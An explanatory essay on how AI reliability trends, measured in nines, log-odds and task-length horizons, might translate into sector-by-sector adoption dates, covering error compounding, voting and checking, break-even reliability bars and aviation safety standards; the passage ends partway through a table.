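# When AI becomes reliable enough to deploy: successive waves of adoption or one final date

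## The question and the ideas it rests on

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how dependably it does a task to a given standard, and different kinds of work require very different levels of reliability. A system that is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough to draft marketing copy, since an editor reads each draft and rejects the bad ones, but not to fly a passenger aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI testing with safety engineering.

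Most paid work lies between the two. If AI systems keep getting more reliable, they will be good enough for some sectors before others, and might enter the economy in successive waves. But progress might be so fast that AI becomes reliable enough for nearly all work at about the same time. A paralegal and a pilot would then have about the same amount of time to prepare, whereas they would have quite different amounts if adoption came in waves.

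### How to measure reliability

A system's *success rate* is the share of its attempts at a task that meet a stated standard, and its *failure rate* is the share that do not. Both rates depend heavily on the standard. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had experienced workers grade AI answers to text-based job tasks. The resulting study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), reports a success rate of 60% if the answer only has to be minimally sufficient without edits, and 27% if it has to be better than an average worker's.

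Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures out of ten, though the percentage barely changes. Engineers therefore measure reliability in nines. Each *nine* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The *time per nine* is how long the failure rate takes to fall tenfold on a given trend. At two years per nine, a system that succeeds 90% of the time today would reach 99.9% in four years.

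Researchers who fit trends to success rates mostly use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A 90% success rate means nine successes for each failure, so its log-odds are about 2.2. The scale has no ceiling, so a trend can follow a straight line on it. The same trend plotted in percentages is an S-curve, which rises slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Above roughly 90%, each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so steady progress on this scale means that each nine takes about the same time. Some writers use base-10 logarithms instead. Zamalloa-Chion (2025) does so in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* because the result then roughly equals the number of nines.

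| Success rate | Failures per million attempts | Nines | Log-odds (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 | 6.9 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 6 | 13.8 |

Long tasks usually leave more room for error than short ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best models of mid-2024 had a 60% horizon of about an hour and a half, but that the 80% horizon had not risen much above five minutes even by late 2025. The related *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given none so far. With a constant hazard rate of 1% per minute, a system completes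 a ten-minute task about 90% of the time.

A sector's *reliability bar* is the success rate below which it will not let a system do a task unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds) may be a useful assistant at 90% and still be unacceptable on its own, and that coding assistants spread widely because programmers check the output. Sectors also measure reliability in different units. Aviation counts failures per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for a whole aircraft is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and that a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed less than one failure in a billion hours.

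The *adoption lag* is the time between an AI system becoming reliable enough to deploy in a sector and its widespread use there. If AI became reliable enough to review contracts in 2027 and most law firms used it for that by 2033, the lag would be six years.

### Capability, dependability and use

Forecasts of automation often run together what a model can do once, how dependably it does it, and whether anyone puts it to work.

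A demonstration needs only one successful run, but a payroll department needs every run to succeed, and the gap between the two is larger than most people would expect. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In five tries, it will succeed at least once 99.999% of the time, but it will succeed on all five only 59% of the time.

An average success rate also leaves out *consistency*, which is whether a system gets the same result when it repeats the same task. Suppose two systems each average 90% on the same ten tasks. One always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its owner can give that task to a person and leave the rest alone. The other succeeds nine times in ten on every task, so its owner has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the success rate *p* on each task, computing (2*p*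 − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first system scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0.64. When they tested real agents, those that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it.

Deployment is distinct from both capability and reliability. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also worked on the reliability study, divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from legal research: a new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan sees limits on speed at every stage. One is the gap between capability and reliability. Others, such as the need to change organisations, laws and norms, would remain even if the system never made a mistake.

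### Three shapes that adoption could take

The date on which AI comes into wide use in a sector is the date it clears the reliability bar there plus the adoption lag. The disagreement is about how these dates are spread over the years when each sector is weighted by the amount of work it contains.

In the first shape, sectors adopt AI in groups, with quiet periods between them. An *adoption wave* is a burst of deployment in the sectors whose reliability bars AI has just cleared. Waves occur only if these bars cluster at levels some way apart, and if the lags between clearing a bar and deployment are short enough, or similar enough across sectors, to preserve the gaps.

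The second shape has a *terminal date*, the date by which AI is reliable enough for nearly all tasks in a stated set. Successive waves of adoption also have such a date, when AI meets the last of the high reliability requirements. The single-date view makes the stronger claim that AI meets most of the requirements at nearly the same time and that little unsupervised work becomes possible long before then.

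A third possibility is that adoption looks like one smooth curve. This can happen if the bars are closely spaced. Bars of 99% and 99.5% are only 0.3 of a nine apart, or about seven months at two years per nine, and an economy with hundreds of occupations spaced like that would show no visible gaps. It can also happen if lags are long and vary from firm to firm, which would blur any gaps between the bars.

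A made-up example shows how the same bars can give all three. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time today, the economy has three groups of sectors with bars at two, four and six nines, and reliability improves at a steady pace.

| Reliability bar | Nines still to gain | Cleared at two years per nine | Cleared at two months per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | year 2 | month 2 |
| 99.99% | 3 | year 6 | month 6 |
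| 99.9999% | 5 | year 10 | month 10 |

With a lag of one year everywhere, the slow trend produces bursts of adoption in years 3, 7 and 11. These waves come entirely from the spacing of the bars, since the technology improves without jumps. Under the fast trend, AI clears every bar within ten months, which for most purposes is one date. If lags instead range from two to fifteen years under the slow trend, firms in the first group adopt between years 4 and 17 and firms in the last between years 12 and 25, so the waves overlap. Evidence about the shape of adoption therefore has to cover the time per nine, the bars and the lags.

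### What a terminal date has to specify

A final date is meaningful only if its author specifies the set of tasks and the standard. Mertens and colleagues specify both. They extrapolate to near-perfect success by 2035 on text-based tasks from a US government list of occupational tasks, with the quality of an average worker as the standard. The date would change if the set included physical tasks or the standard were superior quality.

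Even "near-perfect" needs a number, because success rates of 99% and 99.999% both fit the phrase. They are three nines apart, which is six years at two years per nine. The earlier date is the relevant one for a firm that wants first drafts, but it could be useless to a hospital that wants to stop checking doses.

### Crashing waves are not adoption waves

The MIT study uses *crashing wave* and *rising tide* to describe two patterns of growth in AI capability. The terms are easily mistaken for predictions of when AI will be deployed.

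Crashing waves and rising tides differ in how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, the model succeeds at nearly everything below a certain length and fails at nearly everything above it. A modest improvement then raises that length, and a narrow band of tasks goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. If the success rate falls gently, the same improvement raises it a little on tasks of every length. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Mertens compares the crashing wave to a beach where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over, and the rising tide to a beach where the water rises around everyone.

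The workers' grades supported the rising tide, but they don't show that jobs will change gradually. Mertens and colleagues say they measured capability, not adoption. The study gave each model all the information it needed for the task, which an employer may find costly or legally difficult to do. A rising tide is also compatible with every shape in the previous section. If success rates climb together on most tasks, AI will become reliable enough at about the same time in sectors with the same bar, and later in sectors with higher bars.

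### Earlier forecasts, and who leans which way now

The best-known forecast of successive waves of adoption predates today's language models. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013), of the University of Oxford, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels and nine measures of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each job requires, and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for 702 US occupations. Jobs with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of employment, those between 0.3 and 0.7 made up 19%, and those below 0.3 made up 33%.

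Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with two waves separated by a "technological plateau". The first wave would reach transport, office support and factory production, perhaps within a decade or two. During the plateau, machines would slowly get better at perception and at handling irregular objects, and take over some repair and maintenance work. The second wave would reach management, education, health care, science and the arts, but only once machines had creative and social intelligence.

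This model does not include reliability. Its waves depend on what machines could not yet do at all, and it does not estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. The predicted order also fits language models poorly. In the MIT data, workers accepted 56% of AI answers on management tasks and 57% on arts and media tasks, compared with 64% on office support tasks. These figures cover only the text-based part of each job, but a difference of seven or eight points is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

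The consultancy PwC built on this work in 2018 with *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, which used OECD data on the tasks of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries to describe three overlapping waves of automation. An "algorithm" wave of simple computation and data analysis would put about 3% of existing jobs at high risk by the early 2020s. An "augmentation" wave of form-filling, clerical support and warehouse robots would raise the total to about 20% by the late 2020s, and an "autonomy" wave of driverless vehicles and skilled physical work would raise it to about 30% by the mid-2030s. The effects would reach finance early and transport late. The estimates rest mainly on technical feasibility, and PwC warned that economic, legal and organisational constraints could keep actual automation below these levels. Because the waves overlap, the total might well look like a single rising curve.

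Single-date forecasts are older. Frey and Osborne recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky gave a date but no list of tasks. Many later forecasts of human-level AI do the same, though some define their target more carefully.

Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", mainly because of long lags, which puts him near the smooth curve. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, also expects gradual change, but for a different reason. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes progress as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and he expects artificial general intelligence to blend into the roughly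 2% annual growth of the past two and a half centuries. The scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 is closer to a single, early date. Mertens and colleagues describe their own projections as less extreme than that scenario, even though they treat those projections as an upper bound on speed.

Rabanser and colleagues do not forecast adoption, but their advice fits successive waves better than one final date. They want more autonomous systems to meet higher standards of reliability, and they suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to production, much as regulators certify aircraft. If employers followed that advice, a single occupation could see two waves, one when AI is good enough to assist and another, perhaps many years later, when it is good enough to work unsupervised.

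## How a reliability trend turns into dates

Most jobs consist of tasks with many steps, but many tests of AI systems use short tasks. A forecast of when AI will be reliable enough for a sector therefore has to start with how errors on single steps add up over a whole task.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. The system then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete that task 99% of the time, it would need 99.99% per step. A 100-step task therefore needs about two more nines of reliability on each step than the employer wants for the whole task, and a 1,000-step task needs about three more.

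Compounding also means that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a system complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system with accuracy *p* on each step can complete tasks of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps at a success rate of *s*. At a 50% success rate, a system that is 99% accurate on each step can complete tasks of 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate can complete tasks of 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between the two systems.

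In practice, accuracy per step changes over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model dropped below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. The models made more mistakes per step as the task went on. Their own earlier mistakes were part of the cause, because accuracy fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of previous turns. Earlier mistakes also made larger models less accurate, but did not have this effect on models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

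### Checking and retrying

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but a system that can catch its mistakes will do much better. Suppose a checker passes every correct step and catches nine mistakes in ten, and the system repeats any step the checker rejects. A system that is 99% accurate per step then gets about 99.9% of steps right, and completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

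Voting can have a similar effect without a checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each step repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and the required lead is *v* votes, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵛ). This multiplies each step's log-odds of success by *v*. With 99% accuracy and a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, and the 100-step task succeeds 99.99% of the time.

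The researchers tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, made every move correctly with a lead of three votes. In earlier experiments, the best models had rarely solved the puzzle in one go with more than five or six disks. The method also takes fairly little computation, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The computation for a task with *s* steps therefore grows as *s* × ln(*s*), only slightly faster than the number of steps.

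Much paid work would not meet the conditions of this experiment. The researchers gave the model a strategy in advance, each step had a known right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The model also has to be right more than half the time on each step, because below that its log-odds are negative and voting makes them worse. The errors have to be largely independent too, because a mistake that every run makes will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, mainly because these tended to go wrong on the same steps, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

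Splitting a task into very small pieces also has a drawback, because a model that sees only one step can't notice a mistake in an earlier one. The method in *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, splits the work but has the model look a few steps ahead and compare overlapping predictions, which leaves it enough context to recover from an error. *LEAD* also reports that larger models are more accurate on each step, but that size alone doesn't stop errors from compounding.

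Error correction lets some firms buy extra nines of reliability. An insurer that can break claims into small, checkable steps could pay for several runs of each step, and might reach the reliability it needs years before single runs would provide it. A firm of architects probably couldn't do the same. Error correction is therefore likely to bring some adoption dates forward much more than others, which would spread out the dates across sectors.

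### A half-life for AI agents

Many tasks have no countable steps, so it is often easier to measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, did this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software and research tasks. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, which means the risk of failure per minute is the same at the end of a task as at the start.

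If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

On the same curve, the horizon at any success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 1/69. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold, to roughly five seconds at 99.9%.

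Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while a constant hazard rate would give 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

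### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The distribution has an extra shape parameter, *k*. The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. The consistency of Hamilton's estimates across models convinced Ord. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

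The table shows what these values imply for three workers who each have a 50% horizon of one hour. Each worker's success rate on a task of *t* hours is one half raised to the power *t*ᵏ.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Human (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
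| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better on long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. This correction makes high reliability harder to reach, because it is possible only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon of the one-hour agent shrinks from 52 seconds to about three seconds.

The hazard rate can fall without agents becoming steadier as they work. Ord had already pointed out in his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the hazard rate on each task were constant. The agent fails early on many of the hard tasks, so the attempts that survive are mostly on easy ones. An employer who knows which tasks are easy would see much higher reliability on them than the average curve suggests.

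METR uses a log-logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. According to Ord, it fits only slightly better than the Weibull, but the two curves differ sharply for short tasks. The Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. If horizons double every seven months, the Weibull would reach any given 99% horizon about two and a half years later. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

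METR (2026) compared these and several other curves by fitting each one without one family of tasks and then predicting the results on that family. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. More data of the same kind may not soon show which curve is better, because METR has only about 230 tasks, and a system that is 99.9% reliable would fail once in roughly four passes through all of them. Forecasters can estimate a date for 80% reliability fairly directly from these measurements, but a date for 99.9% depends heavily on which curve they pick.

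### How long each nine takes

These curves relate reliability to task length. Forecasting dates also requires knowing how fast reliability on the same task improves. If the log-odds of success rise by a constant *g* each year, each additional nine of reliability above 90% takes about ln(10)/*g* years, because it adds about ln(10), or 2.3, to the log-odds.

If *g* were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a system that succeeds 90% of the time today would reach 99% in 2.4 years, 99.9% in 4.7 years, 99.99% in 7 years and 99.9999% in 11.6 years. Doubling *g* would halve each wait. The trend never reaches 100%, and none of these dates is a natural endpoint. On a chart of percentages, the system would look finished after about five years, when only a tenth of a percentage point remains, but a sector that requires 99.9999% would still have more than half its wait left.

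Forecasters who start from time horizons can convert them into nines, but the answer depends on the curve.

- With a constant hazard rate, each doubling of the 50% horizon halves the failure rate on a short task, so a nine takes 3.3 doublings.
- On the log-logistic curve, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at about 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, which works out at 3.8 doublings per nine.
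- With a Weibull *k* of 0.6, a nine takes 5.5 doublings.

If horizons double every seven months, as in the data Ord first used, each added nine of reliability takes 23, 27 or 39 months, depending on which of the three curves applies. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had since grown faster, about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, all three figures would roughly halve.

The conversion assumes that the curve keeps its shape and only stretches as models improve. Some evidence supports this. In the data behind Ord's first paper, METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord also notes that *k* has changed little over the years while the overall hazard rate has fallen. But neither observation covers reliability above 99%.

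### Work per nine and time per nine

Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" resembles a straight line in log-odds, but he holds the work per nine constant rather than the time. He told Patel, the podcast's host, that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. That is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, or a *g* of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, so the invented value of 1 is close to his experience. This is his recollection of one product, and he was openly unsure of the number.

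Equal amounts of work take equal time only if the effort per year stays constant. If a nine needs 1,000 person-years of engineering and a company employs 500 people on it, the nine takes two years. If the company doubles its staff, or AI does half the work, it takes one. Karpathy's claim is therefore compatible with nines arriving much faster than he saw, provided that spending on AI keeps rising or the work becomes easier to automate. They could also arrive more slowly if investors lose patience.

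Patel offered another reason progress might be fast. Much of the early work on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now bring to every new task, so he thought adapting a model to a new field might be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he still saw many gaps in what the models understood. If Patel is right, most of the nines AI gains in one sector carry over to the next; otherwise, each sector has to gain them separately, starting on its own date.

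### Adding up the sectors

Once a trend has given the date on which AI clears each sector's bar, total adoption is a weighted sum. Let *w* be a sector's share of all work, *c* the date on which AI clears its bar, and *F*(*x*) the share of that sector's work that uses AI *x* years later. *F* is zero before the bar falls and rises with the sector's adoption lag. Adoption across the economy at date *t* is

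*A*(*t*) = Σ *w* × *F*(*t* − *c*), summed over all sectors.

If AI has *N* nines of reliability today, a sector requires *B*, and each additional nine takes *τ* years, AI will meet that sector's requirement in *τ*(*B* − *N*) years.

Total adoption in this sum only rises, so waves appear as peaks in the yearly rate of adoption. They are visible only if the clearing dates are far enough apart compared with the spread of the lags. For two equal-sized groups of sectors whose lags follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ* years, the yearly rate has two peaks only if the groups' clearing dates are more than 2*σ* years apart. If their bars are *D* nines apart, the clearing dates are *D* × *τ* years apart, so the condition for visible waves is *D* × *τ* > 2*σ*.

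Suppose the bars are two nines apart and each nine takes 2.3 years, so AI clears the second bar 4.6 years after the first. If the lags have a standard deviation of one year, adoption comes in two distinct waves. If the standard deviation is three years, the waves merge into one, because the gap would have to exceed six years to keep them distinct. If each nine takes only three months, AI clears the bars six months apart, and the waves merge even with a standard deviation of one year.

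Slow diffusion and fast progress can produce similar adoption curves. Even if AI became reliable enough for all work on the same day, lags of several years would still spread out its adoption. A smooth adoption curve is therefore weak evidence about how reliability improved.

In real sectors, bars also differ within each group, which blurs the waves further, and when one group is much smaller than the other, its peak may be only a bulge in the larger group's wave. If the sectors with high bars are also slow to adopt, as regulated ones might be, the waves move further apart. For example, if the first group has an average lag of two years and the second has an average lag of five, the gap between their waves grows by three years.

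A sector that starts with supervised AI and later lets it work alone counts as two entries in the sum. Karpathy expects call centres to start this way, on what he calls an "autonomy slider". AI would handle perhaps 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several AIs. The more sectors work this way, the more entries fall between the big groups and the smoother the total becomes.

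Karpathy bases his forecast of a smooth curve on earlier technologies. He told Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the figures for economic output and could not find them, because they spread so slowly that their effects averaged out. This is only weak evidence that lags are long and varied. Economic output combines the effects of every technology, so a wave of adoption could be obvious within offices or hospitals and still not show up in the total.

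### What could produce a single date

If progress accelerated enough, AI would reach reliability thresholds far above its current level at almost the same time. Suppose the system at 90% starts with the same *g* of 1, but *g* doubles every year.

| Success rate | Steady progress | *g* doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 99.9% | 4.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 99.9999% | 11.6 years | 3.2 years |

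The first extra nine arrives only a year earlier, but the last three take about one year instead of almost seven. Sectors that require high reliability would lose most of their extra time to prepare, even though early progress looked fairly ordinary. For this to happen, the acceleration would have to continue all the way up the scale, which it might not do if fixing the rarest errors requires real-world experience that accumulates slowly.

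A single date could also come from one missing ability that every task requires. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's summary of the interview, Karpathy gives continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job, as one example of what models lack. He reportedly thinks that larger models and more training on varied tasks won't supply it, and that it needs new algorithms. Suppose this gap causes one attempt in five to fail in every sector, and all other causes together make one in a thousand fail. Success rates would stay at about 80% everywhere, however much the other failures were reduced. A new method that closed the gap would raise them all to 99.9%, and AI would become reliable enough at the same time for every sector that requires 99.9% or less.

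This works only if other errors are already rare. If they still ruined one attempt in ten, fixing the missing ability would raise success rates from about 72% to 90%, and sectors would go back to waiting for each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%). The same missing ability must also be holding back every sector. The *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* list several weaknesses, including poor handling of images and other media and too little variety in answers, and different sectors could well be waiting for different fixes.

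The third route is for sectors to have nearly the same bar, which might happen if employers only asked AI to match human workers. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. If each extra nine of reliability takes 2.3 years, AI would clear all the bars in that range within about eight months.

Even if every sector required the same reliability, the dates could differ because tasks differ in length. Under a constant hazard rate, a system's reliability is about one nine lower on a task ten times longer. If one sector's typical task takes six minutes and another's takes ten hours, reliability in the second is about two nines lower, even though both demand 99%. For the dates to coincide, tasks would also have to be similar in length, or systems would have to repair their own errors well enough that length hardly mattered.

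### What could stop the trend short

All of this assumes that log-odds can keep rising. They can't if better models don't remove some causes of failure, such as ambiguity. Suppose that 2% of the requests an office receives can be read in two ways, nothing in the files settles which the sender meant, and a wrong guess counts as a failure. Even a perfect system would guess wrong on half of these, or 1% of all requests, so its success rate would never exceed 99%. It could ask the sender what they meant, but then it would need a person for those requests.

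Errors that a system cannot detect also limit how reliable it can become. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that try again until a checker accepts the answer. Retrying removes only the errors the checker catches. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. Of the answers it accepts, 98.9% will be right, however many attempts the system is allowed.

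Stroebl and colleagues tested this on programming problems by taking programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and running them against a much more thorough set. Programs by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one. The researchers also accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program. Even when extra attempts were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if faulty programs did enough harm.

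A ceiling of this kind depends on the method, and a better checker can raise it. Proof-checking software accepts no invalid proofs, so a system that writes formal mathematics can retry for as long as its budget allows. No comparable checker exists for diagnoses or legal advice. Ceilings are therefore likely to vary between sectors, and may fall below the reliability required for deployment in some sectors but not others.

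A ceiling on reliability would barely delay the earlier waves but would remove the later ones. Suppose that 0.5% of attempts fail for reasons that never improve, while the log-odds of success on the rest rise by 1 a year. A system at 90% today would reach 99% in 3 years instead of 2.4, but it would never reach 99.9%. METR tried a curve with the same 99.5% ceiling, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the standard curve without a ceiling.

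## What sets the reliability bar in each sector

How reliable an AI system has to be depends mostly on the consequences of its mistakes. A firm that can fix a mistake with an apology will accept far more of them than one whose mistakes lead to lawsuits or deaths. Regulators, courts and insurers add their own requirements, which in some sectors matter more than the firm's own tolerance for mistakes.

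### The break-even bar

Suppose a person does a task at a labour cost of *W* and fails at a rate of *h*. An AI system does the same task for *A* and fails at a rate of *f*. Each failure costs *L*, including the cost of redoing the work. Unsupervised AI is cheaper than the person when

*A* + *f* × *L* < *W* + *h* × *L*.

The highest failure rate the firm can accept is therefore *h* + (*W* − *A*)/*L*, which is the person's failure rate plus the money saved by using the AI divided by the cost of a failure. The reliability bar is one minus this rate.

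If a firm pays a person $50 to do a task, the person gets it wrong 2% of the time, and each error costs $100, then the break-even failure rate for an AI that does the task for $1 is 2% + 49/100, or 51%. The firm would save money at any failure rate below that.

Suppose that each error on a $50 task costs $1 million. No firm would give people this task unless they rarely failed, so assume they fail once in 100,000 attempts. The AI could then fail up to 5.9 times in 100,000, which puts the bar at 99.994%. The two bars are almost four nines apart, so at two years per nine, AI would clear the second nearly eight years after the first, although both tasks take the same labour.

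Where people almost never fail, each tenfold rise in the cost of a failure adds one nine to the reliability bar, for example moving it from 99.9% to 99.99%. Adoption therefore comes in waves only if there are gaps in the costs of failure, because evenly spread costs would give evenly spread bars. Lowering the AI's price affects the bar less, because the saving can never exceed the labour cost. Cutting the price from $20 to $1 raises the acceptable failure rate from 32% to 51% on the first task and from 4 to 5.9 in 100,000 on the second, which lowers the bar by about 0.2 of a nine in each case.

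The formula assumes that AI and human failures cost the same, which is often wrong. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that a bad email from an employee reaches one customer, while a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands before anyone notices. If an AI failure on the first task cost $1,000 and a human failure still cost $100, the bar would rise from 49% to about 95%.

*L* is also an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time might cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet however well it scores elsewhere.

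### When a person checks the work

Checking creates a second, lower bar for supervised use. Suppose a person can check the AI's output on the $50 task for $5, finds every failure, and redoes the failed tasks at the full $50. Ignoring people's own errors, each task costs $6 ($1 for the AI and $5 for the check), plus $50 if the AI fails. This saves money if the AI fails less than 88% of the time, so a system that succeeds on one task in five would be worth using.

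If checking each output costs $45, the AI has to succeed at least 92% of the time. At $49 or more, checking every output can't save money even if the AI never fails. A clerk can compare an invoice with an order in seconds, but a doctor verifying a diagnosis may have to examine the patient again. Supervised AI can therefore spread early in work like the clerk's, while work like the doctor's may have to wait until AI is reliable enough to use unsupervised.

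Checkers also miss some failures. Suppose a $5 check misses one failure in a hundred on the task where an error costs $1 million. The AI then has to succeed about 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.994% without the check, so the check replaces roughly two of the nines the AI would otherwise need.

### Flagging likely errors

A firm can save most of the cost of checking if the AI can flag the tasks it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a system succeeds on 95 tasks in 100, and a person takes over the ten where its confidence is lowest. If those ten include 90% of its failures, the other 90 contain half a failure on average, so the system succeeds on 99.4% of the tasks it does alone. Its failure rate on the work it keeps falls from 5% to about 0.6% without any improvement at the task itself, and the firm pays a person for a tenth of the work.

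Rabanser and colleagues measure two parts of this ability. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches results, so a calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Only discrimination lets a firm sort tasks by how much they need checking. A system that succeeds 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the firm decide which tasks to check.

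### Bars in safety standards

Some sectors have formal requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on aircraft system failures that could do more harm. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, allows "major" failures, which might significantly increase the crew's workload, about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows "hazardous" failures, which might kill a few people, about once in 10 million flight hours, and "catastrophic" failures, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, about once in a billion flight hours.

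IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with an allowed rate of dangerous failure, according to the software company itemis.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
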